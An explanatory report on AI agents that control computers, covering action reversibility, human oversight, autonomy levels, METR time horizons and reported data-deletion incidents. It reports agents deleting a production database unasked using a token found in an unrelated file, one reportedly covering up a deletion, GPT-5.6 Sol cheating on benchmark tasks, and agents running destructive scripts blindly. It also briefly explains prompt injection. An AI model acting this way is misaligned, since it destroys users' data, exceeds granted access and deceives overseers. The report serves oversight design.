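# Letting AI agents control computers: what automation gains and how much human supervision it needs

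## What it means to hand a computer to an agent

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, that pursues a goal by using a set of tools and choosing each action itself. A computer-use agent has the tools of an ordinary computer user, including a screen, mouse, keyboard, web browser and command line. A person types a request, and the agent does the clicking and typing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents at the end of 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and ByteDance. Twenty-four had been released or had gained major agent features in the preceding two years.

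A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong sentence, which does no harm until a person acts on it. An agent acts by itself, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the same mistake can become a deleted file, a leaked password or an unintended payment.

### The loop

The model acts on the computer only through an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness. The model writes out a request for an action, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers who build on Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of possible actions. The current version has seventeen, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point, typing text and scrolling. The model replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down.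 The harness performs the click and returns the outcome, usually with a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text without requesting an action or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Agents that work through files and typed commands run the same cycle with text instead of screenshots.

One reply can hold several actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so a harness that pauses for approval once per reply could let a whole operation through with one approval. Anthropic tells developers to ask before each action. It also warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and judge whether the step succeeded.

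Even then, the agent sees only a picture of the computer. Chen and colleagues describe the task as control under partial observation, because windows change on their own, a dialog box appears after the agent has settled on a plan, and the screenshot may be out of date by the time the click lands. Clicking a tiny checkbox can have large consequences. A single typed command can replace dozens of clicks, which makes it easier to log, but a mistake in it can do more harm.

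### One errand in ten steps

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear the old drafts and duplicates out of a folder of reports, correct the date on the newest report, and email it to a colleague. These steps range from easy to impossible to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to reverse them. R0 actions change nothing. R1 actions allow exact restoration. An R2 action leaves something that a further step can make good at a known, limited cost, like a booking with a fixed cancellation fee. R3 means that recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort, and R4 means that nothing can recall the effect. Their suggested policy is to let the agent act freely at R0, act and then notify at R1, ask at R2 unless the user has approved a budget, ask every time at R3, and never act on its own at R4. The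 errand looks like this in their terms:

| Step | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the folder | Nothing to undo (R0) |
| 2 | Opens three similarly named reports to find the newest | Nothing to undo (R0) |
| 3 | Creates a subfolder called "Archive" | Yes, by removing it (R1) |
| 4 | Moves forty old drafts into it | Yes, with a record of what came from where (R1) |
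| 5 | Corrects the date and saves over the old file | Yes with a saved copy (R1), otherwise no (R4) |
| 6 | Moves twelve duplicates to the recycle bin | Yes, until someone empties the bin (R1) |
| 7 | Empties the bin | Only from a backup that someone else must restore (R3); without one, no (R4) |
| 8 | Drafts the email and attaches the report | Yes, by deleting the draft (R1) |
| 9 | Presses Send | No (R4) |
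| 10 | Looks in the Sent folder and tells the user the job is done | Nothing to undo (R0) |

Waghmare and Sufi say an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, it can be written back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The email fails the last condition because deleting it from the Sent folder leaves it in the colleague's inbox.

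Papers disagree about which actions are irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a middle category for actions that a second action can offset, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts every sent email as irreversible. The first view seems right for an email that gave the wrong meeting time, but a second email can't undo the disclosure if the first had a list of everyone's salary attached.

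Undoing an agent's edit can also erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The later changes were lost in all eight trials. A more careful merge kept them when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file as it was when both touched the same line. The labels for how hard an action is to undo are also less reliable than the scale suggests. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with the help of AI suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 of the others moved toward "harder to undo".

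How an agent carries out an action can also affect which safeguards apply. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for files and office programs, asks by default before it permanently deletes anything. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this safeguard does not cover computer use, where Claude works the screen directly. So whether Cowork asks before emptying the bin might depend on whether it uses a file tool or the mouse.

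### Where a person can stand

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found four kinds of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. This report adds three more: approving single actions, responding to calls for help, and making repairs.

When a person sets the agent's goal, they see only the request and the access that goes with it. At this point they can block the agent from the mail program or confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and accounts it can reach. They can't yet know that two different reports have nearly the same name.

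A user who approves a plan sees what the agent intends to do. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in the older version of Anthropic's browser extension Claude lists the websites it means to use and its general approach, then works independently within those bounds, except for sensitive actions such as downloads. For the errand, the plan would read "remove duplicates", and most people would agree to that. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, which here would be one wrong file among the twelve.

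A person who approves each action sees the exact click or command before it runs and can in principle stop it, but does not see where the steps are heading. Zhu and Cai add that someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many harmless requests, makes this more likely.

A person watching an agent live can see the whole run and stop the next step, but can't stop a step that has just happened. That is fine when the agent is moving drafts, but too late once it has clicked Send. Live supervision also requires a stop button. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for twenty of the thirty agents and a live "watch mode" for five. Four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

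Handling only the exceptions is much less work for the person. The agent proceeds alone until it, or a rule in the harness, flags a problem, and the person can then give that case full attention. But the person doesn't see anything that isn't flagged. If the agent picks the wrong file and neither it nor the rule flags the choice, the person isn't asked about it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, 52.3% of survey respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. Someone who reviews the errand at that point can move the drafts back or restore the date, but can't stop the email that was sent. Zhu and Cai describe asking for approval after a step that can't be undone as "notification rather than control".

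Repair starts when somebody notices the harm, perhaps a colleague who opens an email and finds the wrong file attached. By then the facts are clearest, but it is too late to prevent anything except a repeat. How much the person making the repair can restore depends on backups and logs set up before the run began.

### Levels of autonomy

Designers often describe these arrangements as ordered levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They name five levels, each after the user's remaining role. In their example, every version of the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and gets the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

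At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent plans and carries out the work, and the user is a *consultant*, who comments and asks for changes but may not be able to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent consults only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

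Because only the user's role changes between levels, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can ask before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues see a case for level 5 when the agent works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that a user who intervened would add errors.

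Current products support the idea that autonomy is a setting. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, browser agents at 4 to 5, and business agents at 3 to 5 once a company has switched them on. Anthropic's current Chrome extension has a drop-down menu where users choose whether to approve each action, let Claude screen its own actions and ask when needed, or skip approvals.

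The top two levels may differ less in risk than they appear to. Feng and colleagues discuss safety frameworks that set thresholds by what a system can do alone, such as earning money. A level 5 agent might cross such a threshold when a level 4 agent does not. But if the level 4 agent needs only "a simple approval" to do the same thing, they argue, the two carry similar risks. They have not measured this, and the argument is strongest when the approver clicks without reading. It is weaker when the approver reads the requests and sometimes refuses them.

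### Misses and false alarms

Any check on an agent, human or automatic, can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. A check with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would stop eight of the harmful actions and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. The person supervising the agent would face 107 interruptions, and only about one in thirteen would concern a real problem.

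Making the check stricter lowers one rate and raises the other. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this trade-off, separates how strict a checker is from how well it tells harmful from harmless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the usual formula for the second quantity:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

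Here *H* is the share of harmful actions caught, *FA* is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The check above has a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12. If its owner wants to miss only 5% of harmful actions, and the checker gets no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, the false-alarm rate has to rise to about 32%. That adds more than 200 interruptions and catches, on average, one or two more harmful actions. A test that scores only hits, in the same paper's words, "rewards suspicion", because a checker that stops everything never misses.

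A better-targeted check can avoid this tradeoff. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. Some runs contained prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in content the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs.

| When the rule asks a person | Share of actions stopped in attack-free runs | Attack actions missed, of 29 |
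|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 12% | 20 |
| Before actions that write rather than read | 22% | 11 |
| According to reversibility class, and before data could leave once the agent has read any | 22% | 0 |

The last rule caused only nine more interruptions than the second across 1,209 attack-free runs. However, the sample of attacks is small, and the whole gain depends on treating an ordinary web visit as a way for data to leak.

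Removing a check saves time but also removes a chance to catch an error before later steps build on it. But keeping every check can make the review itself worse if requests become very frequent, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes. Companies have mostly chosen which checks to keep by type of action. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the company's early agent Operator had to seek confirmation before steps such as sending emails, deleting calendar events or making financial transactions. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Computer use*, advises keeping a person involved in "high-impact actions". On the errand, the agent would ask before emptying the bin and before pressing Send, and perhaps before saving over the old report, but not before the other steps. This arrangement is sensible as long as the system recognises those steps when it reaches them and the person reads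 the question.

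## How reliability falls as tasks grow longer

An agent that can handle a ten-step task may still be unreliable on a thousand-step one, because each added step is another chance to go wrong. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR rates each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take much less time, or more.

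### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours.

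METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its own modelling choices:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

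$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons, if success falls away more gradually for one of them.

Horizons have grown fast, doubling every 131 days since 2023 by METR's estimate. On the current tasks, the 50% horizon is three and a half minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, two hours for OpenAI's o3, and five hours and twenty minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 the leading model was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, worked back from METR's published adjustments, was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. So someone who wanted Opus 4.6 to succeed four times in five had to limit it to jobs of about an hour, and one failure in five is still a lot for work that nobody checks.

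These figures are rough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The growth rate is less uncertain. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

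The test no longer measures newer models reliably. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on November 20, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

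### How small errors add up

Long tasks are much harder because each step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, then a two-step task succeeds with probability *p* × *p*, and an *n*-step task with probability *pⁿ*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its success rate on the 100-step task rises to 90%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same overall reliability.

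The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time. In Ord's model an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, *H*:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = H \log_2\frac{1}{S}$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would succeed on a quarter of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 3.2 hours, its 99% horizon about 9 minutes, and its 99.9% horizon less than a minute.

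In this model, the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes about six doublings, or a little over two years at 131 days each. If both the model and the trend held, agents would go from completing a given job half the time to completing it 99% of the time over that period. That is fast progress by most standards, but until then, an agent doing the job unsupervised would fail more than 1% of the time.

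### Where the measurements depart from a constant rate

Ord's model does not fit Opus 4.6 well. This table compares its predictions, given the same 50% horizon, with METR's fitted curve. Apart from the 50% horizon, the figures in the last column follow from the estimated 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes.

| Success rate | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
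| 25% | 24 hours | about 76 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | about 20 seconds |

The real curve is flatter than a constant failure rate predicts, because Opus 4.6 fails more often on short tasks and seems to do better on very long ones. The top and bottom rows are unreliable, the top because no task in the set takes more than 30 hours and the bottom because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve that METR chose. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, since they need reliability much closer to 99% than to 50%.

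The curve may be flatter partly because agents recover from mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. An agent can recover only from mistakes it can undo or make up for.

Errors at different steps also aren't independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one request in ten at the start and otherwise makes no mistakes. It would succeed 90% of the time, however long the task. A person supervising that agent should check its plan rather than its individual clicks. If an agent instead made random mistakes while carrying out the task, checking its plan would catch very few of them.

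The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. The increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much smaller than the increase from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

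Some of the curve's flatness comes from how it is measured. METR found that the curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. With a rough correction for them, METR's estimates became 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would put the 80% figure at about two and a half hours, so the correction closes much of the gap but not all.

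METR also tried a curve from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients or machines last, in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve, and its estimates for Opus 4.6 imply that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that agents get more careful as they go. Ord's model is still useful for rough estimates, but on these data it overestimates success on short tasks.

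### Shorter horizons on real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result, whereas ordinary work is messier. Naam (2026) compares the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of agents. Naam extrapolates METR's scale to the best models of September 2026 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

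I would not take a ratio of 133 literally, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general index of model ability, not measured. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, only a very large error would close a gap that size.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

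Many of the successes also depended on people. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A success rate that includes such runs measures how well the agent and its supervisor perform together.

Ord's model gives a rough estimate of how much such help can matter. An agent with a 10-hour horizon, working alone, completes a 10-hour task half the time. If a person checks the work every hour, and catches and repairs half of the errors made since the last check, the success rate rises to about 71%. This estimate assumes that errors arise at random and that a person can still fix them an hour later.

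### What an average success rate leaves out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton paper, argues that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, and that researchers should measure the two separately. It takes four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill.

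Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. An agent that always completes the same nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth scores 90%, and so does an agent that completes each task nine times in ten. Users of the first agent can learn which task to do themselves. The second agent could fail at any of the tasks, and it has only a 43% chance of completing the same one eight times in a row.

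METR's results contain a little evidence on consistency. Of the 34 public tasks in METR's set, Opus 4.5 passed 28 on every attempt and failed three on every attempt. It passed the other three in 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts. It was therefore consistent on 31 tasks, and running it again would not have helped with three of the six it got wrong at least once. Thirty-four tasks is a small sample, and consistency may well be lower where instructions are vague.

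Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions change. When METR switched to different software for running agents, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. The drop in scores was statistically significant for both models. A company that tests an agent with one set of software and deploys it with another may therefore get a different success rate from the same model.

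Predictability, in the Princeton paper's sense, is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. A person who handles only the exceptions depends entirely on this ability. An agent that fails 10% of the time but flags nearly all of those cases could be easier to work with than one that fails 3% of the time without warning.

Safety here means how bad the consequences are when the agent fails. An unfinished report and a deleted folder get the same pass-or-fail score. I think this is the most serious gap in the time-horizon figures for deciding where to put a human check, because they show only how often an agent fails, and most failures only waste time.

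### When a check is worth its cost

The value of a check depends on both frequency and severity. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Without a check, the expected loss per action is *q* × *L*. A check that catches a share *d* of harmful actions prevents *q* × *d* × *L* of that. If each check costs *c* on average, it pays when

$$q \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

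In this example with invented figures, one action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $5,000, and a human checker catches half of them. Each check takes the checker 10 seconds, at $60 an hour.

$$0.0001 \times 0.5 \times \$5{,}000 = \$0.25 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{10}{3{,}600} \times \$60 \approx \$0.17$$

The check saves only modestly more than it costs. Over 10,000 actions, it costs about $1,670 and prevents an expected $2,500 of damage. Someone has to spend nearly 28 hours reading requests, of which only one is harmful on average. The check stops saving money if the person needs more than 15 seconds per request or catches fewer than a third of the harmful actions. After 20 hours of this work, a person may well catch fewer than a third. Later sections cover how many harmful actions people catch in practice.

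*c* should also include the cost of false alarms. Suppose each one wastes five minutes, or $5. If the person wrongly stops one harmless action in 100, that adds 5 cents to the average cost of a check, which still leaves a small gain. At two in 100, it adds 10 cents, and the check costs more than it saves.

The same person can do far better by checking fewer actions. Suppose a rule identifies the riskiest tenth of actions, which account for nine-tenths of the harm. Checking one of these prevents an expected $2.25 of damage and costs the same 17 cents. Checking any other action also costs 17 cents but prevents less than 3 cents of expected damage. Checking every action looked worthwhile on average only because the checks on the riskiest tenth prevented so much damage.

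The formula also works for reviewing a whole task. In that case, *q* is the chance that the task has failed, which time horizons help estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unnoticed failure costs $200 and a reviewer catches half of all failures. At an 80% success rate, a review prevents an expected $20 of loss and is worth up to 20 minutes of the reviewer's time. At 99%, it is worth up to one minute. As agents improve on a given task, careful review becomes less worthwhile, unless people respond by giving them tasks with more at stake.

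An expected loss treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 50 cents. This is reasonable for a company that can absorb the $5,000 but wrong when the loss would close the business. Also, *q* is not a stable frequency when somebody is attacking the agent, because someone who plants a prompt injection will aim for the actions that nobody checks.

*L* is often the easiest of the four quantities to change. If a backup reduces the loss from $5,000 to $50, the check in the first example prevents only a quarter of a cent of damage per action, so it is no longer worth 17 cents.

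## Deleted files and databases: what went wrong and what would have limited the loss

Agents can destroy data in seconds, so how much survives depends mostly on what their users set up beforehand. Three incidents from 2026 received wide press coverage. In April an agent deleted a company database, in September another agent deleted 48,000 files, and in October a television season vanished from a server, though an agent may not have been involved.

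### A company database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The founder published an account the next day: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. Railway, the company that hosted the data, replied through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

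1. The agent found that some login details in staging did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single command, containing the token and the volume's ID.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

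Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent that was allowed to work with production-level access. But Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token belonged to PocketOS and that the agent found it on PocketOS's side. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope because Railway's set-up page didn't make the choice clear. So Crane seems to be wrong that nobody could limit a token to the staging environment. Crane's complaint that a token for editing domains could also delete databases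 is better supported, because Abdelwahab describes only one type of token with permissions for particular actions, and it is meant for outside apps.

Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same command from a program took effect immediately, so nobody could stop it once the agent had sent it. Someone watching the agent might have stopped it earlier, when it began looking through unrelated files for a password. A permission prompt just before the deletion would have shown the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits, with nothing to indicate that the target was the live database.

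The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands. The model composed this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. The quoted rule also covered only commands for Git, a program that stores earlier versions of code, so it did not apply to deleting a volume. Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" is sound despite both problems.

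At first the loss looked permanent. Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it later recovered the database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days after the loss, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed it. Crane is still the only source for the description of the original task and the agent's explanation.

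### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files. The only source for the claim is the developer's Reddit post, which was already gone when TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered it. The fullest retelling is *Я щось зламав* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

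The developer wanted to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. The developer told the agent to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that hold no files of their own but redirect to another folder. These junctions led to the developer's live files. Removing a junction is harmless, but deleting everything inside it deletes the real files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written its own clean-up script, which treated the junctions as ordinary folders. The script deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which should have been deleted.

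The agent had instructions not to touch the live files, but its access to the computer still allowed it to delete them. The script ran for 103 seconds and deleted about 540 files a second, so someone who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost several thousand. Reviewing the script before it ran offered a better chance of preventing the loss, but the reviewer would have had to notice that the code didn't check for junctions. Anyone who read only the script's purpose, clearing out a test folder, would have thought it looked right.

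The agent reported the damage itself, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. Git could not restore the files because its stored versions were on the same computer and the script had deleted those too. An index survived, but it only allowed Git to list thousands of file names. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable and adds that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

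An automatic limit might have prevented most of this. If the script had first counted the files it was about to delete, the total would have been more than seven times what the job required. A rule that stopped any clean-up of more than 10,000 files would have blocked the deletion without anyone reading the code, though it would also have stopped the occasional legitimate large clean-up.

### A television season

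In mid-October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the premiere of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from November 22 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edited programmes, and that the agent had deleted the entire project, the product of many hundreds of days of work (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

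TV4 first described a technical breakdown, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated AI's role as disputed from the first day. Gil (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI". Priestley (2026) reported the same finding four days later in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

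None of these reports includes an instruction to an agent, a deletion command or the time the deletion took, so we cannot judge whether a person could have stopped it. TV4's version is better supported because it comes from an investigation and a named executive, although TV4 ran the investigation itself. Without stronger evidence, the case should not count as an agent failure.

The cause of the permanent loss is clearer than the cause of the deletion. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

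### Other reported deletions

In July 2025 a startup founder reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live production database and tried to cover it up. If the agent did try to hide the deletion, the founder could not rely on its account to find out what was missing. The agent in the September case reported its mistake promptly. Gil also mentions two reports from July 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One developer said it had deleted a production database, and the investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on a Mac.

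Claude was supposed to renumber pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, but deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026). Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies away from the user's computer.

Several of these agents were wrong about what they were deleting. The agent at PocketOS mistook a production volume for a staging one, and the September script treated live folders as test folders. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Telling an agent to be careful with important files doesn't help much when it has mistaken them for unimportant ones.

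### How common such behaviour is

We can't work out from press reports how often agents delete data by mistake, because nobody counts the sessions that went well. Twenty reported deletions would be one in 10,000 sessions if agents had run 200,000 sessions, but one in 10 million if they had run 200 million.

The number of deletions is uncertain too. Many people probably never report theirs, and near-misses like those Anthropic has recorded internally seldom reach the press. Incident lists can also include cases that later turn out to have a different cause or a smaller loss. The Swedish season looked like an agent failure on October 14 but probably wasn't one. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", but PocketOS later recovered its data.

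Benchmarks have a known number of attempts. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (*Just Do It!?*, 2026) built one called BLIND-ACT to measure what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. It has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer: 30 look harmless until the agent opens the files involved, 30 are ambiguous, and 30 are contradictory or impossible. One ambiguous task asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

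Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A separate AI model judged whether the agent in each run showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly, and whether it carried out that intention. On a sample of 48 runs, its judgments matched those of human reviewers 93.75% of the time. On average, the agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. Intention rates ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Two small models carried out the intention in only about a fifth of tasks, mostly because they were too weak to finish.

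The 80.8% is a poor guide to everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour and refined them in trial runs until they did so reliably. All nine models are now more than a year old, so the rates are out of date. The findings on warnings may hold for longer. When the instructions told agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the average rate of intention fell to 61.4%, and the rate of carrying it out to about 27%. One agent wrote that a setting would let anyone read and change the user's files, recommended a safer one, and then applied the unsafe one anyway.

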